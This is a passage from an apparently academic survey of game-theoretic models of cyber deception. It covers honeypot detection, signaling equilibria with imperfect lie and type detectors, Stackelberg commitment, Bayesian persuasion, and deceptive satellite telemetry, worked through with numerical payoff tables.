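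| Runs per machine | Decoys flagged | Real machines flagged | Average gain per machine | Gain after the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 (withdraws) | 0 |
| 100 | 84% | 16% | +4.6 | +3.6 |
| 200 | 92% | 8% | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| 400 | 98% | 2% | +7.1 | +3.1 |

If the attacker fixes the number of runs in advance, about 200 is best, since the extra accuracy from more runs doesn't justify running them. It can do better by stopping as soon as one result leads the other by 20, which gives 98 per cent accuracy after about 190 runs on average because clear cases end early.

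The risk of exposure can matter more than time, because any contact with a honeypot is suspicious. Suppose each run on a honeypot has a 1 per cent chance of alerting the defender, and being noticed is as bad for the attacker as attacking the honeypot. Over 100 runs, the defender has a 63 per cent chance of noticing. The attacker's average gain per machine falls from +4.6 to −1.3, even if testing has no other downside, so it would do better to leave.

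Some tests avoid this risk. Vetterl and Clayton's requests left no meaningful entries in the logs of any honeypot they tried. Mladenov and colleagues classified machines from a scanning company's existing records, without contacting the machines. But an intruder inside a company's network has no such records, and honeypot operators can improve their logs.

A defender can also make a machine harder to inspect, for example by encrypting traffic that would reveal its operating system. Kumar and colleagues work out how to divide a limited budget for such obstacles among a machine's features. The best division makes the effort needed to inspect each feature proportional to how much it reveals, so the attacker learns equally little per unit of effort from every feature.

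People do not always judge the value of a test well. Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, asked 48 people with some knowledge of security to steal files from a simulated network of 40 machines, half of them honeypots. Participants could spend about ten seconds to get a score estimating how likely a machine was to be deceptive. The instructions said this test was 50 per cent reliable. If that meant it was right half the time, its β equalled its α and the score gave no information. Participants said afterwards that the tests that took time were not worth it, yet they had used them often, and more than half said the score had influenced their choice of targets.

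### Detecting a lie or detecting the type

Models of deception differ on what sets off the alarm. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen, 2026) makes the chance of an alarm depend on whether the machine is real or a decoy, as in the definition used so far. The detector in Pawlick and Zhu's game responds to lies instead, raising an alarm with probability β when the defender's label differs from the machine's type and with probability α when the label is true.

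| Machine and its label | Type detector alarms with probability | Lie detector alarms with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot labelled "real" | β | β |
| Real machine labelled "real" | α | α |
| Honeypot labelled "honeypot" | β | α |
| Real machine labelled "honeypot" | α | β |

If the defender labels every machine "real", the two detectors behave identically. Suppose instead that it labels every machine "honeypot", that half of them are real, and that β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. After an alarm, the machine is a honeypot with probability 0.8 if the detector is a type detector, but real with probability 0.8 if it is a lie detector. An attacker that confused the two would mostly attack honeypots. The difference also affects the equilibria, because a real machine disguised as a honeypot can set off a lie detector.

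Some practical cues expose a lie, as when a machine announces one program and behaves like another. Others, such as a location at a hosting company, are evidence of whether the machine is a decoy, whatever it claims to be. Neither cue shows the machine's type directly. Each is more common on one type than on the other, and the defender may be able to change it on either.

### Disguising real machines as well

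A defender can reduce the total variation distance by disguising honeypots, real machines or both. Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020) modelled this choice in *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games* and extended the analysis in a chapter of *Cyber Deception* (Bao, Tambe and Wang, eds., 2023). Unlike the labels in the signaling game, the features in this model initially differ between honeypots and real machines, and changing them lowers the defender's payoff.

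1. Chance gives every machine a set of yes-or-no features, with different odds for real machines and honeypots.
2. The defender sees the features and may pay to change one feature on one machine.
3. The attacker sees the result, without knowing which change the defender made, and chooses a machine to attack.

Altering only honeypots worked almost as well as being able to alter both honeypots and real machines when the changes were about equally hard to make on each. Changing either machine can make the two look alike, so the defender picks the easier change. Being able to alter real machines became valuable when they had features that were easy to change but hard to change on honeypots. For example, a honeypot running on a virtual machine may be hard to pass off as a physical computer, but a company can move its real servers onto virtual machines. When the same feature was impossible to change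 on both types, the defender could do little to hide a large difference.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the idea on their 48 participants. One group faced honeypots and real machines with their usual features. A second faced honeypots that resembled real machines, and a third also faced real machines that resembled honeypots. The disguises increased the share of attack attempts that went to honeypots in both the second and third groups. The share was highest in the third group, though not significantly higher than in the second.

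The experiment's design may explain this pattern without any deception. Attacks on ordinary honeypots always succeeded, but attacks on disguised honeypots succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, so participants needed more attempts to get into a disguised one. Disguising real machines raised the success rate of attacks on them from 40 to 80 per cent. Participants who chose targets at random and kept trying until they got in would have made 29 per cent of their attempts on honeypots in the first group, 50 per cent in the second and 67 per cent in the third. Neither the share of successful attacks that hit honeypots nor the participants' final scores differed significantly between the groups.

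The change in success rates also suggests a drawback to disguising real machines. A real server that imitates a neglected honeypot, with an old operating system and known weaknesses, is easier to break into if the attacker is not deterred.

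## Attackers with an imperfect detector

A detector gives the attacker a source of information about a machine other than the defender's label. Pawlick and Zhu added a detector to the signaling game in 2015, and Pawlick and colleagues solved the extended game in their 2018 paper. Both papers use a lie detector, which raises an alarm with probability β on a false label and α on a true one. After the defender labels a machine, the detector raises an alarm or stays silent, and the attacker sees both the label and the detector's result before it attacks or withdraws. The rest of the game is unchanged.

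The payoffs are the same as in the running example (+15, −22 and 0 for the attacker; −10, +5, +1 and 0 for the defender). Zhang and colleagues restate the model and treat the detector as a second move by chance, because neither player can influence β or α during the game. Both players know the two rates. This is a strong assumption about the defender, who would have to know how good the attacker's tools are.

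Pawlick and Zhu had existing detection tools in mind. A program called Honeypot Hunter tested whether a proxy server was a honeypot by opening a false mail server on the user's own computer and trying to connect to it through the proxy. Many honeypots run on virtual machines, so another method times a loop of processor instructions that run more slowly on a virtual machine than on a physical one. The attacker raises an alarm if the loop takes longer than some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more virtual machines but also flags more physical ones, so β and α both rise.

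In the 2018 paper, the label is how busy a machine looks. Honeypots are naturally quiet, but the defender can make one look busy by running programs that send it traffic and move its mouse. The attacker may notice that all the traffic comes from one automated source, or that nobody opens the icons on the desktop. The defender can also make a working machine look quiet by restricting its users, and the attacker may notice that too.

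### Updating on the label and on the alarm

The attacker applies Bayes' rule twice. The label comes first, and gives P(real | label) by the formula for the game without a detector. That result then serves as the prior for the second update:

P(real | label, alarm) = P(alarm | real, label) · P(real | label) / P(alarm | label),

where the denominator adds up the chance of an alarm over both types. For silence, each alarm probability gives way to one minus itself.

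Take a network in which 65 per cent of machines are real and the defender labels every machine "real". The label tells the attacker nothing, so its belief stays at 0.65. Let β = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the rates in Pawlick and Zhu's main example. This is a poor detector, which catches four honeypots in five but also flags half of the real machines. After an alarm, the chance that the machine is real is

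(0.65 × 0.5) / (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54,

and after silence it is about 0.82. An attack pays if the chance exceeds 59.5 per cent, the deterrence threshold, so the attacker attacks the silent machines and leaves the others alone.

### When every machine is shown as real

Suppose for now that the defender always uses the label "real". After silence, an attack is worthwhile if 0.5 × 15p > 0.2 × 22(1 − p), or p above 37 per cent. After an alarm, it is worthwhile if 0.5 × 15p > 0.8 × 22(1 − p), or p above 70 per cent. Whatever the detector shows, the attacker therefore withdraws if p is below 37 per cent and attacks if p is above 70 per cent. Between these thresholds, it attacks after silence and withdraws after an alarm.

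The defender's average payoff per machine then depends on the attacker's detector like this:

| Real machines | No detector | β = 0.8, α = 0.5 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | +0.30 | −3.00 |
| 50% | +0.50 | −1.75 | −5.00 |
| 65% | −4.75 | −2.58 | −6.50 |
| 80% | −7.00 | −7.00 | −8.00 |

At 50 per cent, the detector hurts the defender. Without it, the attacker would withdraw from the whole network. With it, 71 per cent of the silent machines are real, which is enough to make attacking them worthwhile. Pawlick and Zhu report that the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to about −2 at this point, slightly lower than the −1.75 in the table because their defender may also choose its labels.

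When 65 per cent of the machines are real, the same detector helps the defender. An attacker without the detector attacks every machine, while an attacker with it avoids the 60.5 per cent that raise an alarm. More than half of these are real machines that set it off falsely. The defender gains 11 on each real machine the attacker avoids (+1 instead of −10) and forgoes 5 on each honeypot the attacker avoids. The defender's net gain per machine in the network is 0.325 × 11 − 0.28 × 5, or about 2.2. The attacker's payoff also rises, from 2.05 to 3.34 per machine.

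Both sides can gain from the detector because their payoffs are not exact opposites. An attack on a machine that is real with probability q is worth 37q − 22 to the attacker and changes the defender's payoff by 5 − 16q. Both numbers are negative when q is between about 31 and 59 per cent, so an attack in that range hurts both sides. Here, 54 per cent of the machines that raise an alarm are real. An attacker without a detector can't tell these machines from the rest, so it attacks them too. If the defender lost exactly what the attacker won, no such range would exist and a detector could never help the defender.

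The defender benefits from the detector's false alarms, so a perfect detector removes the benefit. With β = 1 and α = 0, the attacker hits every real machine and no honeypot, and the defender gets −10p. That is worse than facing an attacker without a detector, whatever the share of real machines. A smaller improvement in the detector can also remove the benefit. With β still at 0.8 and 65 per cent real machines, the defender benefits from the detector only if α is above about 0.20.

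A defender might therefore want to cause false alarms. Rowe and colleagues suggested making ordinary computers look like honeypots, and *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, recommends planting false honeypot clues on real systems to steer attackers towards safer ones. It argues that skilled attackers are the least willing to touch a machine they suspect. In the example, clues that raised α from 0.5 to 0.6 would improve the defender's payoff from −2.58 to −1.86. If α rose above 0.63, however, so many real machines would set off the detector that the attacker would ignore its alarms, and the payoff would drop back to −4.75.

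### When the defender chooses the labels

A defender that can choose its labels may do better to label its honeypots truthfully. Pawlick and colleagues illustrate this with a better detector, β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. Suppose the attacker believes a label when the detector is silent and believes the opposite when it raises an alarm. A lie then misleads the attacker 10 per cent of the time, when the detector misses it, while a true label misleads the attacker 30 per cent of the time, when the detector raises a false alarm. If the defender labels its honeypots "honeypot", the attacker therefore takes 30 per cent of them for real machines, compared with 10 per cent if the defender labels them "real".

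This temptation disappears if the attacker ignores the alarm, and whether it does depends on the share of honeypots. If every machine carries the label "real", the attacker pays attention to the alarm when honeypots make up between 19 and 83 per cent of the network. If every machine carries the label "honeypot", it does so between 9 and 67 per cent. The four boundaries divide the possible networks into five regimes. ("Production" is the paper's word for machines that do real work.)

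| Honeypot share | Regime | Defender's labels | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Production-dominant | All "real" or all "honeypot" | Attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | Production-heavy | All "real" | Attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | Middle | Both, at random | Uses label and alarm |
| 67% to 83% | Honeypot-heavy | All "honeypot" | Withdraws |
| Above 83% | Honeypot-dominant | All "real" or all "honeypot" | Withdraws |

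In the two heavy regimes, the attacker would respond to the alarm under one label and ignore it under the other. Only the label under which it ignores the alarm supports a pooling equilibrium. With 15 per cent honeypots, for example, a machine labelled "real" is still 65 per cent likely to be real after an alarm, so the attacker attacks anyway. If every machine were labelled "honeypot", the absence of an alarm would lower the chance that a machine is real to about 45 per cent, and the attacker would withdraw from machines that raised no alarm. The defender would then gain by relabelling some of its machines.

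In the middle regime the attacker would use the alarm under either label, so no pooling equilibrium exists. The proof starts from a defender who gives all machines one label and considers how the attacker might treat a machine with the other label. If the attacker ignored the detector on that machine, the defender could use the unused label to fool it every time about one of the types. If the attacker read the alarm backwards, trusting labels that set it off, the defender would gain by relabelling either type. Otherwise, the attacker reads the alarm in the ordinary way, and the defender prefers true labels if α is greater than 1 − β, as in the example above, and false labels if it is smaller. In each case the defender has a reason to relabel the machines of one type.

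### The mixed equilibrium

Both players randomise in the equilibrium that replaces pooling. In the published example, 28 per cent of the machines are honeypots. The defender labels about 9 per cent of the real machines "honeypot" and the rest "real". It labels 47 per cent of the honeypots "honeypot" and the other 53 per cent "real". When the detector raises no alarm, the attacker follows the label. After an alarm, the attacker usually does the opposite, withdrawing from 83 per cent of machines labelled "real" and attacking 83 per cent of those labelled "honeypot".

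This is stable because an alarm leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and withdrawing, and so willing to randomise, whichever label the machine carries. Of the machines labelled "real", 81 per cent are real, and an alarm lowers the attacker's belief that the machine is real to 59.5 per cent. Of the machines labelled "honeypot", 33 per cent are real, and an alarm raises that belief to 59.5 per cent, which is the deterrence threshold.

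The attacker's probabilities leave the defender indifferent between the labels. The attacker attacks a real machine 75 per cent of the time under either label, and a honeypot 25 per cent of the time. In general, the attacker judges a machine's type correctly with probability β/(α + β) if β is above 1 − α, and (1 − α)/(2 − α − β) if β is below 1 − α.

The 2018 paper's formulas for the defender's strategy do not reproduce the published figures of 9 and 47 per cent. The expressions in its two theorems on mixed equilibria appear to have been swapped, and each gives the probability of the opposite label. The equations in the appendix, from which the theorems follow, do yield the published figures. Zhang and colleagues reprint the faulty formulas, so the appendix is the better starting point for applying the model.

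With 28 per cent honeypots, the defender gets about −4.9 per machine, compared with −5.8 if the attacker had no detector. With 50 per cent honeypots, it gets −3.0 instead of +0.5. The pattern is the same as in the simple case, and the choice of labels changes only the size of the effects. For β = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the defender's payoff is −1.92 when 50 per cent of the machines are real, which matches Pawlick and Zhu's "approximately −2", and −3.08 when 65 per cent are real.

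The second figure is worse than the −2.58 that a defender gets if it can only label machines "real". The attacker knows that the defender can relabel machines and takes this into account, so the defender would gain by giving up that option, if it could fix its policy in advance and convince the attacker that it had. In other cases the option helps. When 45 per cent of the machines are real, a defender who labels everything "honeypot" deters the attacker completely and gets +0.45, while one who labels everything "real" gets about −1.5.

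For detectors with β above 1 − α, whether the defender benefits from the attacker's detector depends on the ratio β/α, which is how many times more often a lie sets off the alarm than the truth does. If there are too few honeypots to deter an attacker without a detector, the defender benefits when this ratio is between about 0.7 and 2.2 times the number of real machines per honeypot. When 65 per cent of the machines are real, that range is 1.3 to 4.1.

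With nine real machines per honeypot, the range is about 6 to 20, so a defender with few honeypots benefits only from fairly good detectors. Pawlick and colleagues explain in a footnote that, in such a case, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks the whole network, while one with a good detector becomes more selective. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.15, for example, the defender gets −7.6 per machine, compared with −8.5 when the attacker ignores the detector.

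These results apply to a defender with too few honeypots to make the attacker give up. A defender that can add enough honeypots to do so is worse off against any detector, because it needs more of them. The number it needs per real machine is the earlier figure of 15/22 multiplied by β/α or (1 − α)/(1 − β), whichever is smaller.

| Attacker's detector | Honeypots needed per real machine | Beside seven real machines |
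|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 5 |
| β = 0.8, α = 0.5 | 1.09 | 8 |
| β = 0.9, α = 0.3 | 2.05 | 15 |
| β = 0.98, α = 0.02 | 33.4 | 234 |

The last row gives the accuracy an attacker reaches with 400 independent runs of a test that is barely better than guessing. If an attacker can probe that thoroughly without being noticed, most networks cannot deter it by numbers.

### Why some detectors encourage true labels

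Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if β is greater than 1 − α, so that it catches most lies but raises many false alarms. They call it conservative if β is less than 1 − α, so that it rarely flags a true label but misses many lies. The defender labels its machines quite differently with each kind of detector, even when the two are equally good as measured by β − α.

This is because an aggressive detector rarely misses a lie, so the attacker trusts any label that raises no alarm and is undecided only after an alarm. If the attacker gains as much from a correct attack as from a correct withdrawal, half the labels that raise an alarm must be true to keep it undecided. A false label raises an alarm β/α times as often as a true one, so true labels must be β/α times as common as false ones. Their share of all labels is therefore β/(α + β), which is always above one half. With β =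 0.9 and α = 0.3, it is 75 per cent.

With a conservative detector, the attacker takes an alarm as good evidence of a lie and is undecided when there is no alarm. For the attacker to be undecided, the machines that raise no alarm must include as many false labels as true ones. True labels are more likely to raise no alarm, so the defender must use more false labels than true ones. For β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, only 25 per cent of labels are true. The paper describes the two outcomes as a truth-telling convention and a falsification convention. Lying most of the time doesn't fool the attacker any better, since it knows which convention is in force and interprets the labels accordingly. It judges the type correctly 75 per cent of the time under either convention.

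For a given β − α, an attacker that only wants to choose its targets well does best with a detector whose false alarm and missed lie rates are equal, rather than with either kind. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, it judges 80 per cent of machines correctly. The defender's convention also switches from mostly true to mostly false labels where the two rates are equal, so a slight change in the detector can reverse what a label means.

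### What the authors proved

The result on truthful labelling is proved only for equal stakes, where the attacker gains as much by attacking a real machine as it saves by leaving a honeypot alone. It still holds in the running example, where the stakes are 15 and 22 and about 79 per cent of labels in the published equilibrium are true, but more lopsided stakes can break it. If the attacker loses three times as much on a honeypot as it gains from a real machine, with β = 0.8, α = 0.5 and 40 per cent honeypots, the defender labels every machine "honeypot", so 60 per cent of the labels are false even though the detector is aggressive.

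Pawlick and colleagues also proved that no separating equilibrium exists and that the mixed equilibria exist in the middle regime, and they determined which pooling equilibria each regime supports. In 2015, Pawlick and Zhu had solved only the cases of a useless and a perfect detector analytically. For detectors in between, they used a program to compute equilibria. They found equilibria in which no player randomises when 90 or 20 per cent of machines were real, but none at 60 per cent, a result the later theorems explain.

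The claim that a defender can benefit from a better detector rests on a numerical example. One example is enough because the claim is only that the defender's payoff does not always fall as the detector improves. The example does not show how often defenders benefit in practice.

Numerical experiments in the paper suggested that the attacker's payoff never falls as β − α grows, with the balance between the two kinds of error held fixed, and that equal error rates are best for the attacker at a given β − α. The paper left the proofs for future work, but both results follow quickly from its equilibria. In the running example, let b be the probability that the attacker judges a type correctly in the mixed equilibrium. The attacker's payoff per machine is then the largest of three numbers: 0 from withdrawing, 15p − 22(1 − p) from attacking everything, and 15bp − 22(1 − b)(1 − p) from using the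 detector. A higher b never lowers the largest of the three, and b rises with β − α and falls as the error rates move apart.

The attacker's equilibrium strategy provably earns it the same payoff whatever labels the defender uses. In the published example, the attacker attacks 75 per cent of real machines and 25 per cent of honeypots, even if the defender labels at random or always lies. When the attacker departed from its equilibrium strategy in numerical tests, the defender's payoff almost always rose.

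### How much depends on the kind of detector

Truth-telling depends on the two sides' interests as well as on the detector. In the honeypot game, a defender caught lying is no worse off than one who labels truthfully and is believed, so the defender always has something to gain from lying. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) found that even a weak lie detector can make it possible for a sender to reveal everything when the sender and receiver partly want the same thing.

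Yang, Yao and Zhou, in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, found that better detection can increase lying. In their model, a sender of high or low type sends a message, which is tested by a lie detector that can miss lies and flag true messages. Improving a detector that catches few lies makes the low type lie more, because a message that passes a better test is more persuasive, while improving one that already catches most lies makes the low type lie less. The receiver does best with a detector that has an intermediate true-positive rate, since catching every lie would bring too many false alarms.

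Zhang and colleagues extend the model to a hidden fact that can take any value on a scale, such as a machine's worth, and add a penalty for misreporting. The deceiver overstates the value. Up to a certain point, the target can still work out the truth because each true value leads to a different report. Beyond that point, the reports bunch together and the target cannot tell the values apart, so an investigation that narrows the range becomes useful.

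The strongest assumption in the honeypot game is that the detector responds to lies. Many real cues depend instead on the machine's type. With a type detector, the defender cannot change the chance of an alarm by changing the label, so showing every machine as real is an equilibrium at any share of honeypots. The payoffs from the simple case then apply unchanged, and the defender can still benefit from false alarms, but the argument that aggressive detectors encourage true labels no longer holds. Deterrence also takes more honeypots, because the defender can no longer weaken the attacker's evidence by labelling everything "honeypot". With β = 0.8 and α = 0.5, a defender with 7 real machines needs 12 honeypots against a type detector, compared with 8 against a lie detector.

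## Defenders who fix their deception policy in advance

The defenders described so far choose each label after seeing the machine's type and are free to change it. This freedom can hurt them. In the running example with 30 per cent honeypots and no detector, the attacker ignores the labels and attacks everything, and the defender gets −5.5 per machine. If the defender could commit to labelling some real machines truthfully, the attacker would have a reason to read the labels, and the defender could then mislead it about the rest.

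In game theory, a defender makes a commitment when it fixes a policy for showing or disguising machines before the attacker moves, and the attacker knows the policy. The policy can involve chance, so the attacker may know that the defender disguises each real machine with probability one half, but not which ones it has disguised.

### The advantage of moving first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits and the other (the follower) responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

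| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays a, which gives it 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and plays c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to choosing between a and b by coin toss, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply. Making b slightly more likely than a makes d the better reply. The leader then gets about 2.5, because it has bound itself to play b about half the time, which it would otherwise never do.

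A leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, so commitment never leaves it worse off, as long as an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Police at Los Angeles airport have used a Stackelberg program to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals have used one to assign officers to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues note that these models are practical because the follower needs to know only the leader's policy, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it also has to know the leader's payoffs. The leader still has to know the follower's payoffs in either case.

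### Persuading an attacker who knows the policy

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to how it will reveal information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the idea with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result. If the investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still does best to convict the defendants it incriminates.

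A defender can do the same with labels. Suppose it has 100 machines, 30 of them honeypots, and it labels all the honeypots and x of the 70 real machines "honeypot". Attacking everything with that label would gain the attacker 15x from the real machines and lose it 22 × 30 = 660 on the honeypots, so it withdraws as long as x is no more than 44. The defender can therefore mislabel 44 of the 70 real machines, about 63 per cent. It labels the other 26 truthfully, and the attacker attacks those.

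The attacker leaves 74 machines alone, although it knows that only 30 are honeypots. Its payoff is 26 × 15 = 390, the same as if it ignored the labels and attacked all 100 machines. The defender's payoff rises from −5.5 to −2.16 per machine. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication could give the sender more, so −2.16 is the most the defender could achieve with free labelling at this share of honeypots.

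The prosecutor has the same preferences as a defender who wants the attacker to withdraw from every machine and gains nothing from an attack on a honeypot. The defender in the running example gains 5 from such an attack, but without a detector it would choose the same policy. The attacker attacks only at or above the deterrence threshold, where the defender loses at least 4.5 on average from an attack, even after counting what it gains from observing attacks on honeypots. A defender would prefer to use its labels as a lure only if it valued an observed attack at more than about 16.

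### Why the defender lies more as detection improves

In Min and Ederer's *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (2025), the receiver has a lie detector that catches a false message with probability q and never raises a false alarm. In the earlier notation, β = q and α = 0, so an attacker who sees an alarm knows the machine's type for certain.

Suppose the detector catches 20 per cent of lies. If the defender still mislabels 44 real machines, the attacker catches about 9 of them, leaving only 35 among the unexposed machines labelled "honeypot". The attacker then has a clear reason to withdraw from that group, so the defender can mislabel more machines. It mislabels 55 real machines, of which the attacker catches 11 and misses 44. The attacker attacks the 11 it catches and the 15 that the defender labels truthfully, 26 in total, as before.

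In general, the defender mislabels a share 0.63/(1 − q) of its real machines. This share reaches 100 per cent when q is about 37 per cent, the critical detection rate. Up to that point, neither side's payoff changes. Past it the defender has no more real machines to mislabel, and better detection finally hurts it:

| Lies detected | Real machines labelled "honeypot" | Honeypots labelled "real" | Machines attacked, of 100 | Attacker's payoff per machine | Defender's payoff per machine |
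|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 0% | 26 | +3.90 | −2.16 |
| 20% | 79% | 0% | 26 | +3.90 | −2.16 |
| 37% | 100% | 0% | 26 | +3.90 | −2.16 |
| 50% | 91% | 27% | 32 | +4.80 | −2.82 |
| 80% | 91% | 71% | 51 | +7.65 | −4.91 |
| 100% | any | any | 70 | +10.50 | −7.00 |

The policy is best for a defender who wants withdrawal everywhere, and the last column gives the value of the outcome under the running example's payoffs.

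Beyond the critical rate, the defender starts to label honeypots "real". This protects the real machines labelled "real", whose true labels never set off the alarm, because the attacker fears that label only if some honeypots carry it. At 50 per cent detection, about 6 real machines and 4 undetected honeypots carry the label, which is just enough risk to keep the attacker away.

The critical rate is higher when honeypots are scarcer. It is 84 per cent if honeypots make up a tenth of the network, 63 per cent if they make up a fifth, and only 2 per cent if they make up two-fifths. A defender with few honeypots protects fewer machines to begin with (about 25 of 100 with ten honeypots), but a detector has to be more accurate before it erodes that protection.

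In the free-labelling game, by contrast, the defender can benefit from the attacker's detector. With the same detector at q = 50 per cent, a defender that labels freely gets about −3.9, compared with −5.5 when the attacker has no detector. A committed defender never benefits from the detector, because it could have chosen to reveal anything the detector reveals. The attacker's payoff is the same in both games at every detection rate in this example, so commitment helps the defender without hurting the attacker.

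### Other detectors and vaguer labels

False alarms hurt a committed defender. Min and Ederer show that, when detection is below the critical rate and false alarms are rare enough, the receiver's payoff stays the same and the sender's falls in proportion to the false-alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of true labels, the attacker leaves about 70 machines alone instead of 74. It attacks some honeypots that the defender labelled truthfully, and the defender must mislabel fewer real machines to keep the attacker away from the unflagged group. False alarms do no harm if the detector's flags are pure noise, since the attacker then ignores them.

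Min and Ederer also consider a type detector, which reveals the true state with some probability whatever the sender's message. It has no critical rate. The defender cannot offset detection by lying more, because the defender's labels affect only the machines whose type stays hidden. The defender still mislabels 63 per cent of real machines, and at a 20 per cent detection rate the attacker leaves about 65 machines alone instead of 74. Many of the cues that expose honeypots, such as an address at a hosting company, work like this, so defenders should not expect extra lies to neutralise them.

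However, a lie detector does not hurt a defender that makes no false claims. Min and Ederer let the sender use a vague message, equivalent to "real or honeypot", which is never a lie. The defender gives this label to every honeypot and to 44 of the 70 real machines, and labels the other 26 "real". The attacker withdraws from every machine with the vague label, and the detector never raises an alarm, however good it is. They also prove that lie detection is useless to the receiver if the hidden fact has three or more possible values, such as honeypot, minor server and major server, because the sender then has enough lies to choose from.

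### Policies that bind only some of the time

Full commitment is a strong assumption. Min and Ederer relax it by assuming that the sender's policy binds with a known probability, and that otherwise the sender chooses whatever message benefits it most.

Without a detector, the defender needs truthful labels on 26 of its 70 real machines. When its policy does not bind, the defender labels real machines "honeypot", so it labels them truthfully only when the policy binds. It therefore gets the full benefit of commitment if the policy binds at least 26/70, or 37 per cent, of the time. With 20 per cent detection, it needs only 15 truthful labels, so the policy has to bind at least 21 per cent of the time.

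A better detector can hurt the attacker if the policy binds less often than that. Suppose it binds 20 per cent of the time. While detection is below about 21 per cent, the labels don't deter the attacker, who attacks every machine unless an alarm has exposed it as a honeypot. A defender who wants the attacker to withdraw from every machine then labels its honeypots "real" and hopes the attacker catches the lie. As detection improves within this range, the attacker's payoff rises from 3.9 to about 5.3. Above 21 per cent, the labels deter again and the payoff drops back to 3.9, so an attacker that catches 30 per cent of lies is worse off than one that catches 20 per cent. The payoff stays at 3.9 until detection reaches 37 per cent.

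This result depends on the assumed preferences. A defender who gains 5 from each attack on a honeypot does not want the attacker to expose its honeypots, so it would label them truthfully. The attacker's early gain and later drop would both disappear.

### Why cheap-talk models reach different conclusions

Without commitment, lie detection tends to reduce lying. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe a model by Dziuda and Salas (2018) in which a sender has a type between 0 and 1 and always wants the receiver to think it is high. Low types claim to be high, while moderate and high types tell the truth. A moderate type doesn't exaggerate because, if the detector caught it, the receiver would take it for one of the lowest types. Each sender weighs its own risk of being caught, and better detection raises that risk. A committed sender instead chooses one policy for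 all cases, and lies as often as it can while keeping the receiver willing to believe the message.

Balbuzanov also studies cheap talk, but with a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's. If the sender can make only precise claims, a fully revealing equilibrium exists when detection is perfect and at some intermediate detection rates, but not at rates close to 0 or just below 1. The receiver's best possible payoff can therefore fall as detection improves. Vague messages remove this problem by allowing full revelation at every sufficiently high detection rate. They have the opposite effect in Min and Ederer's model, where the two sides have no common interest and vagueness gives the sender a safe way to mislead.

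In Sadakane and Tam's model, each inspection lowers the receiver's payoff. In the best equilibrium for the receiver, the information it gains from inspecting raises its payoff by exactly the same amount. The receiver ends up better off only because the threat of inspection keeps moderate types honest. An attacker deciding whether to probe machines gets this benefit only if the defender expects the probing and has some types of machine for which honesty is the better choice. In the honeypot game, the defender has no such types.

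Commitment can also change the form of the deception when the hidden fact is a quantity. *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reviews results in which, under certain conditions, a committed sender's best signal varies linearly with that quantity. In the standard cheap-talk model, without commitment, the sender reveals only the interval in which the quantity lies.

### An application to satellites

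*STARDIS* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies committed signaling to satellites. A satellite has little computing power, so its intrusion detection competes with its ordinary work. It is most efficient to scan when the processors are idle, but an attacker that learns this pattern strikes when they are busy. The attacker can learn it from telemetry, the status data the satellite sends to the ground.

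The defender therefore fixes a policy that gives the probability of each telemetry message for each true state of the scanner and processors. The attacker intercepts some of the messages, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and uses that belief to time its attacks. The defender can also delay messages so that the attacker's information is out of date. A "credibility budget" limits how far the defender can manipulate the telemetry.

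Xiao and colleagues report that the scheme significantly reduces the attacker's utility in their model. Unlike in the decoy example, the defender tries to minimise the highest payoff the attacker can expect. An attacker can always ignore a signal, so it never does worse with one than without one. If nothing limited the defender, the best telemetry would therefore reveal nothing. Elaborate signals are useful only because the telemetry has to remain believable.

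### Whether an attacker can know the policy

Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples in which commitment is realistic, such as prosecutors who are legally required to disclose evidence and medical researchers who must register a trial before they enrol patients. Companies have no similar legal duty to tell intruders how they label their machines.

Commitment is a more plausible assumption for an automated defender than for a person who sets up decoys by hand. The automated defender's policy is code, and a program that labels every new machine by the same rule will not depart from it to disguise one more server. Attackers can also learn the rule by buying a decoy product and running it a thousand times, or by pooling what they have found in many networks that use the product. If the program draws secret random numbers for each machine, the defender could even publish the rule, since the rule alone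 would not reveal which machines are disguised.

But an intruder cannot see which version of the program is running. Once attackers believe the policy, the defender in the running example could switch to labelling every real machine "honeypot", and its payoff would rise from −2.16 to +0.7 until the attackers noticed.

Attackers would notice such a crude change quickly. Under the original policy, a network with seven real machines and three honeypots would have no machine labelled "real" only about 4 per cent of the time. A smaller change is harder to spot. If the defender mislabelled 75 per cent of real machines instead of 63 per cent, an attacker would have to see the labels of about 250 machines to tell the difference with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. To detect either change by counting labels, the attacker must also know the share of real machines.

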